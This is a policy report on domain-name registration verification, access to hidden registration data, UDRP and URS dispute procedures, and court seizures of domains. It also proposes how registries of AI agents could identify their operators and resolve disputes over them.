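The body would also need data like Domain Metrica's to choose which providers to review. Some of it could come from the reports of refused agents that the draft AI AGENT Act would require from large platforms. Platforms may refuse agents to shut out rivals, so a high number of refusals should lead to a review but never count as proof of a breach.

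Protecting innocent customers would be harder than it is for domain names. An agent may hold passwords, payment permissions and records of past conversations, and whoever receives these can spend the operator's money and read its customers' messages. The accrediting body should therefore not transfer them to a new provider without each operator's consent. It could require providers to keep a list of operators and an up-to-date copy of each agent's settings with an independent escrow company, leaving out passwords and payment permissions. Each operator would then choose another provider and grant new permissions.

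Fifteen days would be too short for operators to change providers, because they have to test their agents again after the move. The accrediting body could let existing agents with clean records run under supervision for a few months, while the removed provider took no new business. The new provider should check each operator's identity before issuing a credential, so that operators who had used the old provider for fraud could not move with the others.

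## Finding the person behind a name or an agent

The buyer of pro-belfius.com apparently used another person's name and contact details, and ICANN's rules did little to prevent it. They require a registrar to confirm that a new customer can be reached by email or phone, but not to verify the customer's identity. If the domain had hosted a fake login page, the registrar could still have suspended it. But police trying to arrest the fraudster, or a bank trying to sue, would have found someone else's details in the registration record.

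### What registrars check

The accreditation agreement obliges registrars to check the contact details that registrants supply. Susan Payne, who chairs the GNSO's council, explained the checks to governments at a June 2026 session (transcript in ICANN, 2026). The registrar checks the format of the data, such as the phone number. It must also send a message to the email address or phone and get a reply within 15 days of a registration, a transfer, or a change to the registrant's name or email address. If nobody replies, the registrar must confirm the details by hand or suspend the name. The name can be live in the meantime.

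The registrar does not have to repeat the check at renewal, or when the same customer buys another name with the same details, but it must verify the details again if a renewal reminder bounces. Giving deliberately false details breaches the registrant's contract and allows the registrar to suspend or cancel the name, but an invented street address will usually go unnoticed if the email account works.

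The 15 days are largely a holdover from an earlier agreement. Owen Smigelski of the registrar Namecheap, formerly of ICANN's compliance staff, told the session that the 2001 agreement gave registrars 15 days to correct inaccurate data, and that the negotiators of the 2013 agreement reused the number because registrars had already built systems around it. Another reason he gave for not checking in advance is that some people buy a name to use for their own email and can't receive a message there until the name works. Those customers could confirm by text message instead, since the rule accepts either.

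### How the public directory closed

For decades anybody could look up a domain name in a public directory called WHOIS and read its owner's name, address, phone number and email. Security researchers used the directory to link phishing sites registered with the same details, and spammers collected contact details from it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and from then on any registrar with European customers took a risk if it published personal details without a legal basis. That month ICANN issued a temporary rule that required registrars to hide most personal details of people the law covered and allowed them to hide everyone's. A permanent Registration Data Policy replaced it in August 2025, according to the GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a briefing for governments. In January 2025 the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) replaced WHOIS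 as the lookup system for generic domain endings. A search for a typical .com name now returns the registrar, the dates and the name servers, but not the owner.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, yet ICANN does not require registrars to treat the two differently. Governments asked again in May 2026 for companies' details to be public. ICANN's board chair, Tripti Sinha, answered in August that the rule would stay as it was, according to *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* (2026) in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief. Registrars will instead get guidance and new data fields for marking a registrant as a company. The board approved these in March 2022, but more than four years later ICANN had not begun to implement them.

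### Asking for hidden data

An investigator who wants a domain's hidden registration details asks the registrar for them. In November 2023 ICANN opened the Registration Data Request Service, a single online form for these requests. ICANN only forwards each request to the registrar, which decides whether to release the details and replies to the investigator directly.

Registrars choose whether to take part, and some left during the pilot. Governments want participation to be compulsory, because otherwise an investigator has to approach each registrar that has not joined separately. ICANN's published monthly usage figures are a poor guide to how often investigators find the person they are looking for. They leave out requests made by other routes, and a registrar can grant a request but supply only a privacy service's contact details.

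Police can also request data through governments. Gabriel Andrews of the FBI told the June session that a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty usually takes 6 to 12 months, because it passes up through one country's justice department and down through another's. Andrews considers the process worthwhile for evidence at trial but poorly suited to registration data. A voluntary request is quicker, but the registrar may refuse it.

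ICANN has a separate rule for emergency requests for registrants' data, meaning those that involve an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, or of serious injury or child exploitation. An early version gave registrars 24 hours to respond, with extensions of up to three business days. ICANN's security advisers objected in December 2023 that responses to such threats are measured in minutes. The version published in May 2026 allows 24 hours, or 72 in exceptional circumstances. It has no effective date because ICANN still needs a way to confirm that a request comes from the police. Without one, a stalker posing as a detective could obtain a home address. ICANN plans to test login systems run by the FBI and INTERPOL, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems*.

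The GNSO approved a design for the permanent system in 2020, but ICANN's board declined to adopt it in March 2026. A new team has until February 2027 to revise the 18 recommendations, and someone must then build the system. More than eight years after registrars began hiding the data, disclosure still depends on a pilot service that the board has extended to December 2027.

### Privacy and proxy services

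An investigator whose request succeeds can see registration data that is hidden from the public, but privacy and proxy services can hide it from the investigator too. A speaker in ICANN's *GAC Discussion on WHOIS and Registration Data Issues* (2026) explains that with a privacy service, the customer remains the registrant but the public record shows the service's contact details. With a proxy service, the service is the registrant and lets the customer use the name, so the customer may not appear anywhere in the registration record. Many leading registrars now supply one or the other by default.

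Under the accreditation agreement, a registrant that licenses a name to somebody else, as a proxy does, accepts liability for harm from the name's wrongful use unless it discloses the user's identity and contact details within seven days to anyone who provides reasonable evidence of that harm. This is a clever rule because it lets proxies protect their customers' privacy while giving them a reason to identify those who cause harm. It works only if the victim can afford to sue and the proxy has enough assets to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

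ICANN's community finished a policy for accrediting these services in 2015, but work on implementing it stopped in 2018. Regular meetings resumed in January 2026, with a draft due by the end of the year. The options range from an accreditation agreement for every provider to no accreditation, with the duties passed down through the contract between registrar and registrant. Going without accreditation would be cheap, but ICANN could not directly enforce those duties against a provider that ignored them.

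### Europe's rule

Article 28 of the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to make registries and the companies that sell names keep accurate and complete registration data. They must publish their verification procedures and any data that is not personal, and respond within 72 hours to justified requests for personal data from people with a lawful claim to it. ICANN's policy allows 30 days for an ordinary request. Article 28 covers sellers of .com names as well as sellers of names with country endings.

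Article 28 does not say how to verify anyone, so a registry may claim to comply whether it sends a confirmation email or asks for a passport. Its clearest effect so far is on companies' data. Domain Brief reports that Germany's registry has shown companies' details since December 2025 and that Austria's was to follow on 1 October 2026.

### The fight over 15 days

Governments want registrars to finish the existing check before a new name goes live. In May, Caballero (2026), then chair of the GAC, asked ICANN's board and the GNSO for talks on the gap between registration and verification. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that the GAC repeated its recommendation at a meeting in Bali in October and proposed continuing the talks until ICANN meets in Lisbon in March. The GAC did not issue the recommendation as formal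 consensus advice, which would have been harder for the board to set aside. It named a contract amendment as one possible route, which would require another industry vote.

Two registrars have published figures against the change. OpenSRS's *Does Whois verification timing affect DNS Abuse rates?* covers names sold in March 2026 through a wholesale brand of the registrar Tucows. Among names registered with details that Tucows had not already verified, 48% passed the check on the day of registration and about 25% passed over the next two weeks. Tucows suspended 25% on day 15. In a sample of names used for DNS abuse, customers had registered 82% with details already verified on an earlier name, and only 2% went offline for failing the check.

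Namecheap's *The ICANN86 verification debate* (2026) analysed 5.35 million names at a related registrar, Spaceship, over a year. Of the names Spaceship suspended for abuse, 98% had passed the email check. Half had been registered for more than 69 days when they were suspended, although Smigelski stressed that this is the names' age, not how long the abuse lasted.

These figures come from companies that oppose the change, but they are hard to dismiss on the narrow point. Fraudsters can open an email account and click a link, and if they click within a minute, it makes no difference whether the deadline is 15 days or none.

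The figures are weaker evidence of harm to honest customers. Namecheap emphasises that 8,647 of the 10,219 names suspended for failing the check, or 85%, had no involvement in abuse. The other 15% did, about ten times the rate of abuse among all names in the study. Failing the check is therefore a useful warning sign, even though few fraudsters fail it. Waiting would also inconvenience most customers very little, since 56% of those who pass do so within an hour and 82% within a day. OpenSRS warns that a working website could go offline whenever its owner changed an address or moved to another registrar. But the governments' recommendation concerns newly registered names, so a rule could exempt transfers and updates.

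Sushil Pal, who represents India in the GAC, told the June session that the change was one software tweak and asked for evidence from more than two companies. Pal also mistakenly applied Tucows's 2% to all of the world's roughly 400 million domain names, when it is 2% of the abusive names. If abuse everywhere matched the rate in Namecheap's study, the check would catch about 125,000 names. That may justify a small software change, though Ashley Heineman, who represents registrars on the GNSO's council, disputed that the change would be small. The check would not stop the buyer of pro-belfius.com, who needed only a working inbox.

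### What stronger checks achieve

Identity checks are harder for a fraudster to pass than a request to reply to an email. The best evidence comes from INFERMAL, a 2024 study for ICANN of what attracts malicious registrations. According to the European registries' association, as reported in Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*, the study linked checking a customer's details when the account is opened, or before the purchase, to 70% fewer malicious registrations. INFERMAL warned against basing rules on that result alone.

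Their caution is justified, because a registrar that checks customers in advance may also charge more or refuse anonymous payments, either of which would deter fraudsters. The study also compares registrars in one market, so some of the missing fraudsters will have bought their names elsewhere. If every registrar had to check, the fall in abuse might be smaller than 70%, because fraudsters would have nowhere easier to go and more reason to learn how to pass the checks.

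A country registry can apply one rule to everyone who wants a name under its ending. Denmark's registry began checking registrants' identities in 2017 and later reported a steep fall in online shops suspected of selling counterfeits under .dk. The checks may not explain the whole fall, because a registry that starts checking identities has usually decided to get tougher in other ways too. CENTR credits the low abuse under European country endings to several measures together, including cooperation with the authorities. The fall in abuse also doesn't measure how many honest buyers gave up at the identity check and chose .com.

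### The case against identity checks

Cost is the most common objection to identity checks. CENTR says practice varies widely among country registries and that the smaller ones lack automated tools and access to official registers. A global registrar faces a harder task, because it would have to recognise identity documents from every country where it has customers, for a product that may earn it very little each year. CENTR recommends basing checks on risk and giving buyers reasonable time to respond, so that registries don't treat every buyer as a possible criminal.

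Stolen identities are a more serious problem. A fraudster with a photograph of somebody's passport may pass the check, and the police then visit the victim. The check still raises costs for fraudsters, especially those who need thousands of names. But one stolen passport is enough if a single verified account can be used to buy a thousand names, and the Tucows sample suggests fraudsters have learned that it can.

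Identity records can endanger dissidents even when the public can't see them, because a government that controls the registry can demand them and thieves can steal them. The Nicaraguan government, which had four news outlets' .ni names shut off, could also have demanded copies of the owners' passports if the registry had held them. An editor whose home address reaches a hostile government may have to leave the country, a much greater harm than a phisher suffers by having to buy a new name.

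Checking only some customers would reduce these harms. The GAC wants identity checks after suspicious activity. A registrar could ask for proof of identity when a new customer buys fifty names resembling those of banks, but not when someone buys one name for a blog. An honest customer who failed the check would need a way to appeal. ICANN's contracts don't require any way to contest a suspension for abuse, and CENTR reports that registries and registrars see no need for such a requirement.

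### What registries of AI agents would need

A hotel can use an agent's cryptographic key to recognise the agent that paid last week, but not to find out whom to sue. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

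It is easier to hold an operator responsible once it has been identified. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot was on the airline's own website, so its operator was obvious. When an agent emails a hotel from a rented server, the hotel has no such clue to who operates it.

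Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, meaning people or companies that can own things and be sued. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each act against them as it happened. Tying the record to a person is the most useful part, and it does not depend on the rest, which is far more ambitious. They leave testing the design in practice as an open question. They also point out that employees often run agents their company has not approved, so a registry should record a company's name only after somebody with authority to bind the company confirms it.

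The email check would be nearly useless for agents, because an agent can open an inbox and answer the message itself. Checking each agent separately would also be impractical, because a travel firm might start thousands of booking agents in a morning and shut each one down after a single reservation. The registry should verify the firm once, thoroughly, and let it sign a short-lived credential for each agent it starts. Registrars already let customers reuse verified details, and fraudsters exploit this, so the registry would need to be able to cancel every credential issued under a verification as soon as that verification proved false. It should also verify the firm again when its ownership changes.

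Someone has to keep a record of which legal person is behind each credential. Under S. 5051 that would be the FTC, while technical identifier schemes can leave it to the company that enrols the agent. A government digital identity system could reduce what that company has to store. Estonia, for example, issues digital identities that people use to sign contracts, and an operator could use the same kind of signature to accept responsibility for an agent's key. The company would then hold a signature instead of a copy of a passport. Operators in countries without such a system would need another way to identify themselves, such as an entry in a company register, but small agent registries will have the same trouble getting access to those registers as small domain registries do.

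Some operators will hide behind a front company, much as domain registrants hide behind proxies. The seven-day rule for domain names would work well for agents too. A company that lends its name to somebody else's agent should pay for the harm the agent does unless it promptly identifies the real operator to a victim who presents evidence. The registry could require companies that offer this service to post a deposit or carry insurance, so that money would be available to compensate the victim of a fraudulent booking.

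The registry should also settle the terms of disclosure before it collects any records. ICANN hid its registration data in 2018 and is still designing a process for requesting it. A hotel deciding whether to accept a booking needs to know only that a verified operator exists. A customer who has paid for a nonexistent room needs the operator's legal name and should get it within days. From the start, the police would need an authenticated way to request records.

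Finally, the registry should not require every operator to identify themselves. An agent that reads public web pages for a journalist poses little risk, and recording who runs it could do a lot of harm. Verified identity makes sense where an agent takes payments, signs contracts or acts on other people's accounts, because a victim will need someone to hold responsible.

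## Private arbitration of disputes over names

A panel under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) can decide who should hold a domain name without knowing who the registrant really is. The bank Belfius, for example, won pro-belfius.com even though the registration data apparently belonged to somebody else. If the registrant seems to have stolen an identity, the panel will usually keep the victim's name out of the published decision, which is why the title of the Belfius case includes "Name Redacted".

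The UDRP also covers names that fall outside the duty to act on abuse. Pro-belfius.com led only to an inactive site, so the bank had no phishing page to report. It could file a UDRP complaint without waiting for a customer to lose money.

### A clause in every customer contract

Whoever bought pro-belfius.com accepted the UDRP along with the registrar's terms. The UDRP, adopted in 1999, was the first of the community policies that ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) obliges registrars to follow. Resellers must put the same terms in their own contracts. The registrar of pro-belfius.com is Hosting Concepts, whose Openprovider brand has a *Domain Registration Agreement* (2025) that makes every name subject to "suspension, cancellation, or transfer" to resolve a dispute over it.

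The policy, reproduced in ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026), requires the customer to take part in a "mandatory administrative proceeding" when a trademark owner complains. ICANN can change the policy, and a customer who objects to a change can only cancel the name, without a refund.

These terms are one-sided, but they solve a problem that courts handle badly. The bank, the registrar and the registrant may be in three countries, and a judge in one may have no power in the others. Under the UDRP, the registrar carries out the decision wherever the registrant lives. A cybersquatter (someone who registers another company's trademark as a domain name) cannot avoid the UDRP by choosing a different registrar, because all registrars use the same clause. Nearly 100 country-code domains also use the UDRP or a version of it.

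Registrars benefit too, because the policy keeps them out of disputes between their customers and trademark owners.

### Three tests applied to pro-belfius.com

The complainant must prove all of the following:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

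Belfius won, so the panel must have found all three. The first was easy, because the name is the bank's trademark with "pro-" in front. A complainant does not need a registered trademark. CircleID's *Can an Open-Source Project Have Unregistered Trademark Rights?* describes a decision in which the software project LIBBITCOIN's reputation among its community was enough.

A registrant can win on the second test by showing that they run an honest business under the name, are commonly known by it, or make fair non-commercial use of it, such as criticism. It is difficult to prove that someone has no legitimate interest in a name, so panels ask the complainant for a plausible initial case and then expect the registrant to answer it. The buyer of pro-belfius.com could offer very little in answer, because the site was inactive and the buyer had used someone else's identity.

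The third test was harder because the name had apparently not been used. The policy gives four examples of bad faith, none of which neatly describes an unused name: buying a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit, repeatedly registering names to keep trademark owners from having them, disrupting a competitor, and attracting visitors for gain by causing confusion.

An early WIPO decision, *Telstra v. Nuclear Marshmallows* (2000), dealt with this problem. Somebody had registered telstra.org, which used the name of Australia's largest telephone company, and left it unused. The panelist decided that doing nothing could count as use in bad faith, depending on the circumstances. The trademark was famous, the registrant had hidden behind a false identity and shown no sign of an honest plan, and the panelist could not think of a lawful use for the name. Pro-belfius.com fits this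 description closely. The reasoning stretches the word "use" a long way, but under a stricter reading Belfius would have had to wait for a fake login page to appear before it could win.

The third test also protects registrants who bought a name honestly and misused it later. Suppose a web designer registers a client's name with permission, then keeps it after they fall out. The client will probably lose, because the designer did not register the name in bad faith. Many country endings require proof of either bad-faith registration or bad-faith use, not both. Investors who own old names fear that under such a rule they could lose a valuable name over a single careless advertisement.

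### Two months from complaint to transfer

The complainant chooses one of five organisations, called providers, that ICANN has approved to run cases. WIPO is the largest. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2015) set the timetable.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The registrar locks the name and sends the provider the registrant's details | 2 business days from the provider's request |
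| The provider checks the complaint and sends it to the registrant | 3 days from payment of the fee |
| The registrant replies | 20 days, or 24 on request |
| The provider appoints a single panelist | 5 days from the reply or the missed deadline |
| The panel decides | 14 days from its appointment |
| The provider sends out the decision | 3 business days |
| The registrar carries it out | After 10 business days, unless the registrant sues |

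If everyone uses the time allowed, the case takes about two months. The lock prevents the registrant from moving the name to another owner or registrar, but the website and email keep working. A bank that finds a live fake login page therefore has to ask the registrar to suspend the name for abuse, and it can use the UDRP afterwards to keep the fraudster from getting the name back.

The complainant pays the provider's fees. For a complaint covering up to five names, WIPO has long charged $1,500 for one panelist and $4,000 for three panelists. Either side can ask for three panelists, but a registrant who does so pays half the total fee. Most complainants also pay a lawyer. The procedure still costs far less than an international lawsuit, though far more than the few dollars the registrant paid for the name.

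A panel can only order the registrar to cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, and cannot award damages or costs. Complainants rarely choose cancellation, because the name then goes back on sale. Large companies therefore accumulate names they do not want and pay to renew them every year. WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) proposes a true cancellation that would take a name off the market until somebody showed a legitimate reason to have it. ICA is the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain-name investors.

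A registrant who loses has ten business days to sue the complainant and send the registrar proof. The registrar then leaves the name with the registrant until the parties settle, the lawsuit ends, or the court rules that the registrant has no right to the name. To make this possible, every complainant must agree in advance to the jurisdiction of a court, usually where the registrar has its main office or at the registrant's recorded address. The court can consider the dispute afresh under its own law. In some countries, however, the law gives the losing registrant no grounds to sue, and elsewhere suing often costs more than the name is worth. WIPO and ICA report that cases rarely reach a court.

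### Who wins, and how often

WIPO handled 6,282 disputes in 2025, its highest total so far and up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These include disputes over country-code domains. *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026), by GigaLaw, a US law firm that tracks all five UDRP providers, attributes about 44% of that year's UDRP decisions to the four providers other than WIPO.

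The number rose faster in 2026. Domain Brief's *Die Zahl der UDRP-Entscheidungen steigt im dritten Quartal um 16 Prozent* (2026) reports GigaLaw's count of 2,527 decisions between July and September, which covered 4,117 names. Panels transferred 3,864 of the names and cancelled 57, so complainants won about 95% of them. Registrants kept the other 196. The share of cases that complainants won should be similar, because 86% of the cases concerned a single name.

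Over a longer period registrants have done somewhat better. WIPO and ICA count some 7,000 dismissals in the registrant's favour among almost 80,000 WIPO cases, or about 9%. Complainants pay in advance and most registrants never reply, so a high success rate for complainants is to be expected and is little evidence of whether panels are fair.

In CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*, Philip Corwin, a lawyer who co-chaired an earlier ICANN review of trademark protections, calls the UDRP the most effective measure against DNS abuse that ICANN is likely to create. There is some support for this in the number of names affected. Panels take away about 4,000 names a quarter, or roughly 32,000 in two years, while ICANN's enforcement of the duty to stop abuse led to action against just over 25,000 in its first two years. But the ICANN figure excludes names that registrars suspend without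 any pressure from ICANN, and a UDRP case takes two months, which is far too slow for a phishing site.

The UDRP is better at preventing further fraud than at remedying fraud that has already happened. In its review of 2025, WIPO mentions a domain name whose holder nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. The panel could take the name away, but if the money had been sent, the victim would have needed the police or a court to recover it.

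### Does the complainant choose the judge?

Because the complainant chooses the provider, a provider that often ruled for registrants might lose business. Two early studies concluded that this was already happening. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, found in *Rough Justice* (2000) that trademark owners favoured the providers most likely to rule for them. Michael Geist, a law professor, examined about 3,000 decisions in *Fair.com?* (2001). Complainants won 83% of cases when the provider picked a single panelist, but only 60% when both sides helped choose a panel of three. At the National Arbitration Forum, now called Forum, six people decided 53% of the single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of the cases those six decided.

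The Canadian provider eResolution, which ruled for registrants more often than its two larger rivals, closed at the end of 2001.

Trademark owners replied that three-member and single-panelist cases were different from the start. Registrants who pay for a three-member panel generally have a name worth defending and an argument to make, while most single-panelist cases go unanswered. This is a strong objection, and because of it the effect of panelist choice cannot be determined from the gap between 83% and 60%. The concentration of cases among six people is harder to explain. The rules did not require a provider to spread cases more widely, but one that wanted to look neutral could have done so.

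The studies are a quarter of a century old, and the rules on choosing a provider have not changed. Providers have no common standard for admitting, training or removing panelists. Panelists may also represent parties in other UDRP cases, so a lawyer can help shape a line of decisions and then rely on it for a client. A WIPO and ICA team considered a rotation, in which each case would go to the next panelist on a list, but did not agree on one. Some members thought that language and experience should count, and a ban on panelists acting as lawyers might leave too few experts. Random assignment from a list of panelists who speak the right language would easily address the concern about language. It would also produce the evidence that has been missing since 2001, because panelists would receive similar cases and should then have similar results.

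Disputes over criticism sites show why the choice of panelist matters. Most panels have transferred a critic's domain name when it is identical to the trademark, with nothing added to signal criticism. Some observers believe panelists still differ on this, partly because national laws on free speech differ. A critic who loses before an unsympathetic panelist cannot appeal within the UDRP.

### Complaints that should never have been filed

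Some companies use the UDRP to try to take a name they have no right to, often after the owner has refused to sell it. The rules define this as reverse domain name hijacking. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three 2026 decisions against complainants who sought names that had been registered before their trademark rights existed. Such complaints are very unlikely to succeed, because a registrant cannot normally have targeted a trademark that did not exist.

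Panels made this finding for 18 names in the third quarter of 2026, and WIPO's panels have criticised complainants or their lawyers for abuse in about 500 cases over 25 years. These numbers probably understate the problem, since some registrants will give up a name instead of paying a lawyer to defend it, and a panel may not notice an abusive complaint that nobody answers.

An abusive complainant only loses the fee and has the finding published. WIPO and ICA advise against making losers pay costs. Their team argued that awards would be unenforceable without money held in advance, and that registrants could collect from companies more easily than companies could collect from cybersquatters. The second point is less convincing, because a losing cybersquatter already loses the name. Complainants already pay a fee when they file, and providers could add a deposit that they returned unless the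 panel found abuse.

AI could make the problem worse by making complaints easier to write. In 2025, one WIPO panel set a higher standard of scrutiny for AI-generated pleadings from either side and warned that they "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has checked them thoroughly.

### A faster procedure that few companies use

ICANN created the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) for obvious cases under the new endings it introduced after 2012, such as .shop. The complainant must meet a higher standard of proof than in the UDRP, and the fee is a few hundred dollars. The registry locks the name within a day of hearing from the provider, the registrant has 14 days to reply, and an examiner then decides within a few days.

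If the complainant wins, the name leads to a notice instead of the registrant's site. The registrant remains the holder on record, and the suspension lasts until the registration expires, or one year longer if the complainant pays to extend it. After that, anyone can register the name.

The URS handles abusive complaints better than the UDRP does. It bars a complainant for a year after two abusive complaints or one deliberate and important falsehood. It also allows appeals, though WIPO and ICA describe the various forms of appeal as complicated and unclear.

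Domain Brief reports 101 URS decisions in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier but only 4% of the number of UDRP decisions. Of the 192 names involved, 162 ended in .shop, so one or two large campaigns could account for the increase. The most likely reason for the URS's limited use is that it does not cover .com, which accounted for two-thirds of the names in that quarter's UDRP decisions. Trademark owners also dislike having to watch a suspended name until it expires and then race to buy it.

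The team assembled by WIPO and ICA agreed that the UDRP needs a faster route but did not agree on its design. One option is to suspend a name without appointing a panel when the registrant does not reply, and to appoint one only if the trademark owner wants a transfer. This would save money in the obvious cases. But it depends on honest registrants reading the notice, and some now ignore it because it comes from an organisation they have never heard of and has attachments. The team therefore also wants registrars to warn their own customers.

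### A review that has not begun

In 2011 ICANN's community agreed to review the UDRP, and it has postponed the review ever since. A motion of the GNSO Council (2025) put off the next steps by another six months and asked for data on cases since 2012. Corwin writes that no registry or registrar would join a panel on the subject at an industry meeting in April 2026. According to Domain Brief's *Die Reform ist vorbereitet, begonnen hat sie niemand* (2026), the review had still not started by September and was not on the programme of ICANN's annual meeting.

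WIPO and ICA meanwhile did much of the preparatory work themselves. WIPO is close to trademark owners, and ICA's members own the kind of names that trademark owners want, so their agreement on a point is good evidence that both sides could accept it. Their agreement is weaker evidence about WIPO's own role, because WIPO helped to design the UDRP and runs more cases than any other provider. Corwin, who helped to found ICA, wants ICANN to treat the report as advice and hold a full review of its own.

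Corwin and the WIPO-ICA team agree most clearly on adding an appeal. The team unanimously supported one in principle but did not settle who would hear appeals or whether appeal rulings would bind later panels. Nominet, the registry for .uk, already has an appeal stage, and in 2024 the parties appealed only 4 of 237 decisions. Nominet sees this as a success, because panelists have a reason to be careful when their decisions may be reviewed. An appeal would most help registrants in countries where they cannot sue, if they could afford the fee.

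A smaller change, affecting international bodies such as UN agencies, is further along. These bodies often have legal immunity and are reluctant to accept a court's jurisdiction, which the UDRP requires of complainants. In June 2026 ICANN published draft rules that would let a registrant who lost to such a body take the dispute to binding arbitration, where new arbitrators would decide it afresh under the same three tests.

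### Contesting a suspension for abuse

The UDRP at least gives a registrant notice, time to reply and a decision from someone outside the registrar. ICANN's contracts don't guarantee any of these when a registrar suspends a name for abuse.

In a May 2025 white paper, NetBeacon suggested five narrow topics for new ICANN policy. One would guarantee registrants a way to challenge a registrar's or registry's mistaken action against abuse. Another, checks on a customer's other names, is the subject of the GNSO's current work. Governments have since asked for work on abuse of subdomains and on coordination against botnets, but the GAC's briefing does not list recourse for registrants among their remaining priorities.

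The working group on associated domain checks discussed remedies, but its early view was that existing procedures, contracts and laws already provide some safeguards. Those safeguards are weak. In a June 2026 presentation on registrants' rights, ICANN (2026) noted that registrars must tell customers how to raise concerns and resolve disputes with the registrar. A customer who follows that procedure may end up dealing with the same employee who suspended the name.

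A process like the UDRP would be too slow and expensive for reviewing mistaken suspensions. A shop that loses its website and email by mistake needs an answer in a day or two, and its owner will not pay $1,500 for one. Registrars could instead give a written reason for each suspension, have a second person review it within two days of an objection, and pay for an outside reviewer if the customer still disagreed. Fraudsters would object too, but they would gain nothing from it because the name could stay suspended during the review.

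### Disputes over agents

*AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026), a presentation from the network-security company Infoblox, includes an "accepted universal domain takedown process (UDRP)" among the reasons to use domain names for listing AI agents. Under the UDRP, the bank Belfius could win the name pro-belfius.com from a fraudster who ran a fake Belfius assistant there. But the process is neither universal nor quick, and it covers only trademarks.

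It would also miss many agents in Williams's design, which gives each agent a longer address beneath an organisation's domain name. A software company could host agents for hundreds of customers under one domain. The UDRP mostly does not apply to these longer addresses, because a panel could act only on the whole domain, which would cut off every other customer's agents too. WIPO and ICA suggest that anyone who sells or licenses addresses beneath a domain should put the UDRP in their customer contracts. Companies that host agents could do the same.

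A registry that lists agents independently of domain names could have operators accept a similar clause when they join. The clause should cover an agent's name and any claim about whom it represents, since an agent called "Travel Helper" can still tell people that it works for the bank Belfius. Such disputes suit quick arbitration, because the bank can say whether it authorised the agent and the operator can produce a contract if there is one. The clause should require proof of either bad-faith registration or bad-faith use, not both. Otherwise a contractor who had listed a hotel chain's agent with permission could keep it running under the chain's name after the contract ended.

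Transfer makes little sense as the main remedy, because the bank does not want the fraudster's software or its cryptographic keys. The panel should cancel the credential and reserve the name for the bank. The registry could suspend the credential within a day of a well-documented complaint and restore it if the operator produced proof of permission. The registry should also assign the panelist, so that complainants cannot choose a sympathetic one.

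Disputes over harmful conduct need a different procedure from disputes over names. Suppose a travel firm uses its own name and its agent sells hotel rooms that do not exist. A UDRP-style complaint would fail because the firm has a right to the name. To rule on the customer's claim for a refund, a panel would have to find out what the agent promised, whether the firm told it to make that promise, and whether a fault in the developer's model was responsible.

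UDRP panels are not equipped to judge an AI agent's conduct, because they normally decide on written submissions without a hearing and cannot compel anyone to produce evidence. Even the content of a public website can be hard to prove later. CircleID's *Capture Before the Letter* reports an analysis of 301 WIPO disputes that found substantial gaps in the Internet Archive's copies of the sites. A panel judging an agent's conduct would need the power to demand the operator's logs, treat a refusal as evidence against the operator, and consult a technical expert.

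The WIPO-ICA team doubted that cost awards would work without funds held in advance, so an agent registry would also need operators' deposits or insurance in place before the first dispute. It couldn't charge the UDRP's $1,500 fee, because nobody would pay that to recover the price of a hotel room. It could instead cover the cost from operators' listing fees. WIPO and ICA estimate that one cent from each domain registration and renewal would raise about $2 million a year for the UDRP. An agent registry would begin with far fewer listings and would have to charge more for each.

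## Courts, trusted reporters and blocklists

A UDRP decision takes effect only when the registrar carries it out, and a phishing site often stays online until the registrar suspends its name. Trustname put off that step for weeks. Other organisations can act when a registrar does not. A court can order the registry to take over a name, some registries act quickly on reports from organisations they have chosen, and browsers and mail services can block a name that still works.

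### Court orders to a registry

In June 2026 US investigators sought to seize cfake.com and socfake.com, which led to a site full of fake sexual images of famous women. In the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), a magistrate judge in New Jersey ordered Verisign, the .com registry, to point both names at name servers chosen by the government, so that visitors would see a seizure notice, and to lock the names so that nobody could change or transfer them. A privacy service hid the owner, but that mattered little because the order required nothing from the owner, the registrar or the hosting company.

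The judge signed the warrant the same day an agent swore to the evidence by telephone. The agent had to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that somebody had used the domain names to commit a crime. The owner had no chance to reply before the judge signed.

A court has this power because of where the registry is. Verisign keeps the list of all .com names, whoever sold them, and as a Virginia company it must obey US courts. Until 2012, site owners thought that a foreign registrar and foreign servers put a name beyond the reach of those courts, because a US order could not bind a foreign company. Prosecutors in Maryland then obtained a warrant against Verisign over Bodog.com, a Canadian-owned gambling site that had registered its name with a registrar in Vancouver. Geist (2012), in *All Your Internets Belong to US, Continued*, called this authority a "super-jurisdiction", since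 most countries claim authority only over sites with a real connection to them.

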